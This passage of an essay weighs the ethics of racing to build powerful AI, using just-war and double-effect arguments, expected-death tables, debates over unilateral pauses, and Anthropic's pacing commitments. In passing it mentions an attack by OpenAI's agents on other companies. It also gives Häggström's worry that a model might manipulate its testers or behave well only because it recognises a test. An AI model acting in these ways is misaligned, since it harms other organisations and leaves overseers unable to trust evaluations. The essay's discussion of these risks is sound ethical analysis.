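| Only careless rivals build it | 8% | 640 million | 276 million |
| The careful company joins and makes the industry safer | 5% | 400 million | 285 million |
| The careful company joins and speeds up the race | 9% | 720 million | 273 million |

Compared with nobody building the system, going ahead is expected to take 115 million more lives than it saves, so it is disproportionate. If careless rivals will build it anyway, the company prevents an expected 240 million deaths by joining them and raises the expected number of people cured by 9 million. The company's action is the same in both comparisons, so whether it is proportionate depends on the baseline. Even when rivals are careless, joining them is justified only if the company makes the industry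 safer. If it speeds up the race instead, it adds 80 million expected deaths.

The result also depends on how much good one expects from AI. The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone now alive will die anyway unless AI prevents it, so extinction is just a "shuffling up of deaths". Suppose a successful system would give each person 1,000 extra years, while extinction would take 40 years from each. Even a 90 per cent chance of extinction would then pass the proportionality test, since each person would lose an expected 36 years and gain an expected 100. On this reasoning, immortality can justify almost any risk, just as national survival could for Lewis and Sagan's nuclear planners. But Decker's remark about shuffling would also apply to the people a bomber kills, and nobody leaves them out of the calculation because they would have died eventually.

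### Whether others will build it anyway

Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the reasons companies carry on. He illustrates it with Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". He insists that explaining behaviour does not excuse it. When companies combine this reasoning with a wish for profit, he compares them to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by acting selfishly but both would be better off if neither did.

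A military example shows the problem with comparing an action only to what rivals would do otherwise. A pilot knows that bombing a minor supply depot would kill 800 civilians. If he refuses, his commander will send a less careful pilot who will kill 1,000. The first pilot might reasonably decide to fly, because 200 fewer people would die. But the commander cannot justify the raid this way. He has to judge whether destroying the depot is worth 800 lives, and cancel the raid if it is not.

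The AI industry has no commander, but its leading companies could try together to do what a commander would do. In the example above, a careful company may be right to join if it cannot stop the others, but the industry as a whole still fails when judged against the baseline in which nobody builds. Each company can excuse its own building by saying that its rivals will build anyway, and by building it helps make that excuse true for them. A company that relies on this excuse should therefore work hard to bring about conditions in which its rivals would not build.

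In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Häggström responds to such arguments that Chinese leaders are probably no keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is a good reason to attempt an agreement, but it does not show that either government would keep one.

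### Whether there is a less dangerous way

Much of the good that developers promise is medical, and some of it might come from specialised systems that predict how a drug will behave but cannot break into computer networks. A rule modelled on Lewis and Sagan's nuclear necessity principle would forbid building a general, autonomous system for work that a narrower one could reliably do. Developers would probably answer that nothing narrower could cure most diseases within ten years. They may be right, but the rule would require them to show it.

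A company could also pause. In the autumn of 2026, people who worry about AI argued over a strategy they called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters want companies and their employees to stop building powerful AI at once, whatever their competitors do, and to warn the public. Anthropic, quoted in a commentary on Amodei's September essay, has argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider public deliberation that is missing. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds that precautions are expensive and that companies can take them only while they have a lead. If the leaders paused, he expects the companies behind them to catch up and everyone to take more risks. Mechanize, a company, sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views.

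*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), describes a pause that largely avoids these objections. One leading company would announce that it had stopped trying to make its models more capable, and would move the staff to alignment and product work. If its competitors did not pause too, it would resume training. It would lose some of its lead but would not permanently leave the field to less careful companies. Irving admits that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the pause was working, and companies do not usually act on such evidence.

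Walzer accepted the bombing of Vemork only once using commandos was no longer a realistic option. His judgment supports trying a conditional pause, and a company that has never tried one cannot say that the safer method has failed.

### What developers have given up for safety

Walzer requires accepting costs, so statements of concern are not enough. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). In late July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among them. A few days later the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist,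 Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for ways to coordinate in future, not for a slower pace now. The letter is strong evidence that many developers foresee a serious danger, but weak evidence of care, because most signatories gave up little by signing it.

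OpenAI has taken more costly steps. After its agents' attack on other companies, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A company loses money when it gives up a planned release, so shelving the model is better evidence of care than a letter.

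But withholding a model does not remove all the danger. Häggström observes that a company has to run a model internally to test it, and a very persuasive model might manipulate its testers. He also doubts that companies can trust the results, since a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test. That doubt applies mainly to models that pass, so a company that shelves a model for failing is still acting on real evidence.

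Anthropic's promises are easier to measure. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. In November he proposed a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones. In the meantime, Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days.

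Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that this offer left him nearly speechless. He assumes that AI will reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it after six more generations of models, and that all progress halts during each wait. Anthropic's 14-day waits would then add 84 days. On the same assumptions, the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the year or more that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. By Amodei's standard, the law's waits might be long enough, but Anthropic's voluntary wait is much too short.

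Häggström leaves out a larger concession. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic also put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. But he adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected these measures to cost the company much.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

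Walzer requires sacrifice only up to roughly the point where more would doom the whole operation. Anthropic might say that it has reached this point, because it can set an example for other companies only while it is successful. But Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that is not in the lead can still set an example to some extent. If so, Anthropic could slow down a good deal more before its plan failed.

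### Consent

In Häggström's taxi example, the driver who wants to jump the opening drawbridge at least asks his passengers first. Häggström wrote in August 2025, about the coming release of GPT-5, that Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. The same complaint applies to any company that thinks its work might kill everyone.

Häggström does not think the rules for medical consent can simply be applied to AI. If each person on Earth could refuse a large engineering project as a patient can refuse an operation, almost nobody could build anything, and the progress that has made people richer would stop. If a majority decides instead, the people who voted against the project have not consented to it. Häggström therefore asks for something weaker, a collective decision by well-informed voters in elections where the risks of AI are a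 central issue. He saw no such decision in 2025. He thinks companies would need this approval even if their systems turned out to be safe, because the companies expect to transform the labour market and most of society.

Decker replies that we all risk other people's lives without asking them. A driver may run somebody over, and a person with flu may give it to someone who dies. Decker concludes that merely raising somebody else's risk of death cannot be wrong, and adds that anyone who argues about how much risk is acceptable has "acceded to consequentialism".

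The first point is correct, and Häggström would agree with it, since he accepts a risk of one in 10^30. The second is a mistake. Double effect has always required people to weigh unintended harms, and Anscombe cared how many people an air raid on a dockyard would kill without being a consequentialist. The comparison with driving also leaves out that drivers impose risks on one another and mostly share the benefits, and that voters can change the speed limit or take licences away. Dworkin's objection to nuclear risks applies here too, since a farmer in Bolivia has no control over an AI company in California.

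Decker also believes that people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. He may be right about many of them. But if a patient is awake, her surgeon has to ask her before a dangerous operation, even if he feels sure she would agree. Nobody can promise immortality, so companies would have to ask people to accept the danger in return for benefits that are also uncertain.

Amodei agrees that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and he wants laws that would bind his own company. This only partly answers Häggström, because Amodei asks the public how fast and under what rules companies should build AI, while arguing that they should not stop.

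### A flat rule against racing

Some critics reject this kind of weighing. In an online forum debate about Anthropic, one argued that racing towards an event that could cause human extinction is simply wrong, like murder, and that it does not become permissible because other companies are doing it. In the critic's analogy, if several people plan to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. The critic defended the rule partly on the grounds that people are bad at predicting the effects of their actions, so they should distrust a clever argument for building something that might kill everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also calls building such a thing evil, but he allows that someone might have "a damn good reason" to continue, so his rule is not quite absolute.

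The defender in the forum debate argued that a careful company at the frontier could lower the total risk by doing safety research that requires access to the most advanced models, setting standards that other companies might copy, and having more influence over regulation. If only one company in the world could cause extinction, the defender would call it highly reckless to continue, because that company could remove the danger by stopping. But the defender said Anthropic cannot remove the danger this way, and everyone may die anyway if it stops. The defender compared Anthropic to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critic answered that a surgeon may not operate on people without their consent.

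The critic is more convincing about the surgeon than about Bob. Bob's killers intend his death, so the absolute ban on killing the innocent applies to them whatever anyone else is planning. A developer intends nobody's death, so that ban does not settle the developer's case. Häggström reckons that a rule against imposing any risk of extinction would forbid crossing the street, so the flat rule needs a threshold for how much risk is too much. A speed limit is also somewhat arbitrary, but it is useful because drivers overrate their skill. For the same reason, it could be sensible to bar companies from building any system that their own experts think has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, even though this rule does not follow from double effect.

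The critic could also accept that a company might be allowed to continue, or at least be less clearly wrong, if it loudly told the public that it was building a potential doomsday machine and lobbied governments seriously to shut down the whole industry. Amodei's warnings partly meet these conditions, but he has not asked anyone to shut the industry down.

### The careful company and the lesser evil

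The case for a careful company resembles the defence of nuclear deterrence as a lesser evil than Soviet domination. In both, people who consider themselves responsible build something terrible because they fear what worse people will do if they hold back. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to this reasoning in a plan that the essayist Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under the plan, the good companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safer. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says he would prefer a pause by everyone or, failing that, by the most safety-minded companies.

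An AI company has a stronger case than a nuclear deterrer on the question of intention. Grisez rejected the lesser-evil defence of deterrence because a deterrer has chosen to kill innocent people if deterrence fails. A careful company makes no such choice, so it needs to show only that its work is proportionate and that it takes enough care. An absolutist can therefore consider the company's defence even while refusing to consider the deterrer's.

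In other ways the deterrer has the better case. A nuclear arsenal is meant to restrain the enemy by making an attack less likely. An AI company's models do not restrain its rivals in this way, and Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He hopes that well-made AI will help defend people against AI that others build carelessly. That would be a real benefit, but the company can do good only by going through with the dangerous act of using its systems, whereas a deterrent can work without anyone firing a missile.

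The defender in the forum debate also opposed unilateral nuclear disarmament and asked why AI should be different. One difference is that a country would lose more by disarming alone than a company would by stopping alone. Grisez expected such a country to fall under Soviet rule. The company would lose its income and its influence over the industry, but its employees would be in no more danger from its rivals than anybody else. It could also keep its staff and computers and start again if the pause failed, as Irving proposes, while a conquered country might not get a second chance.
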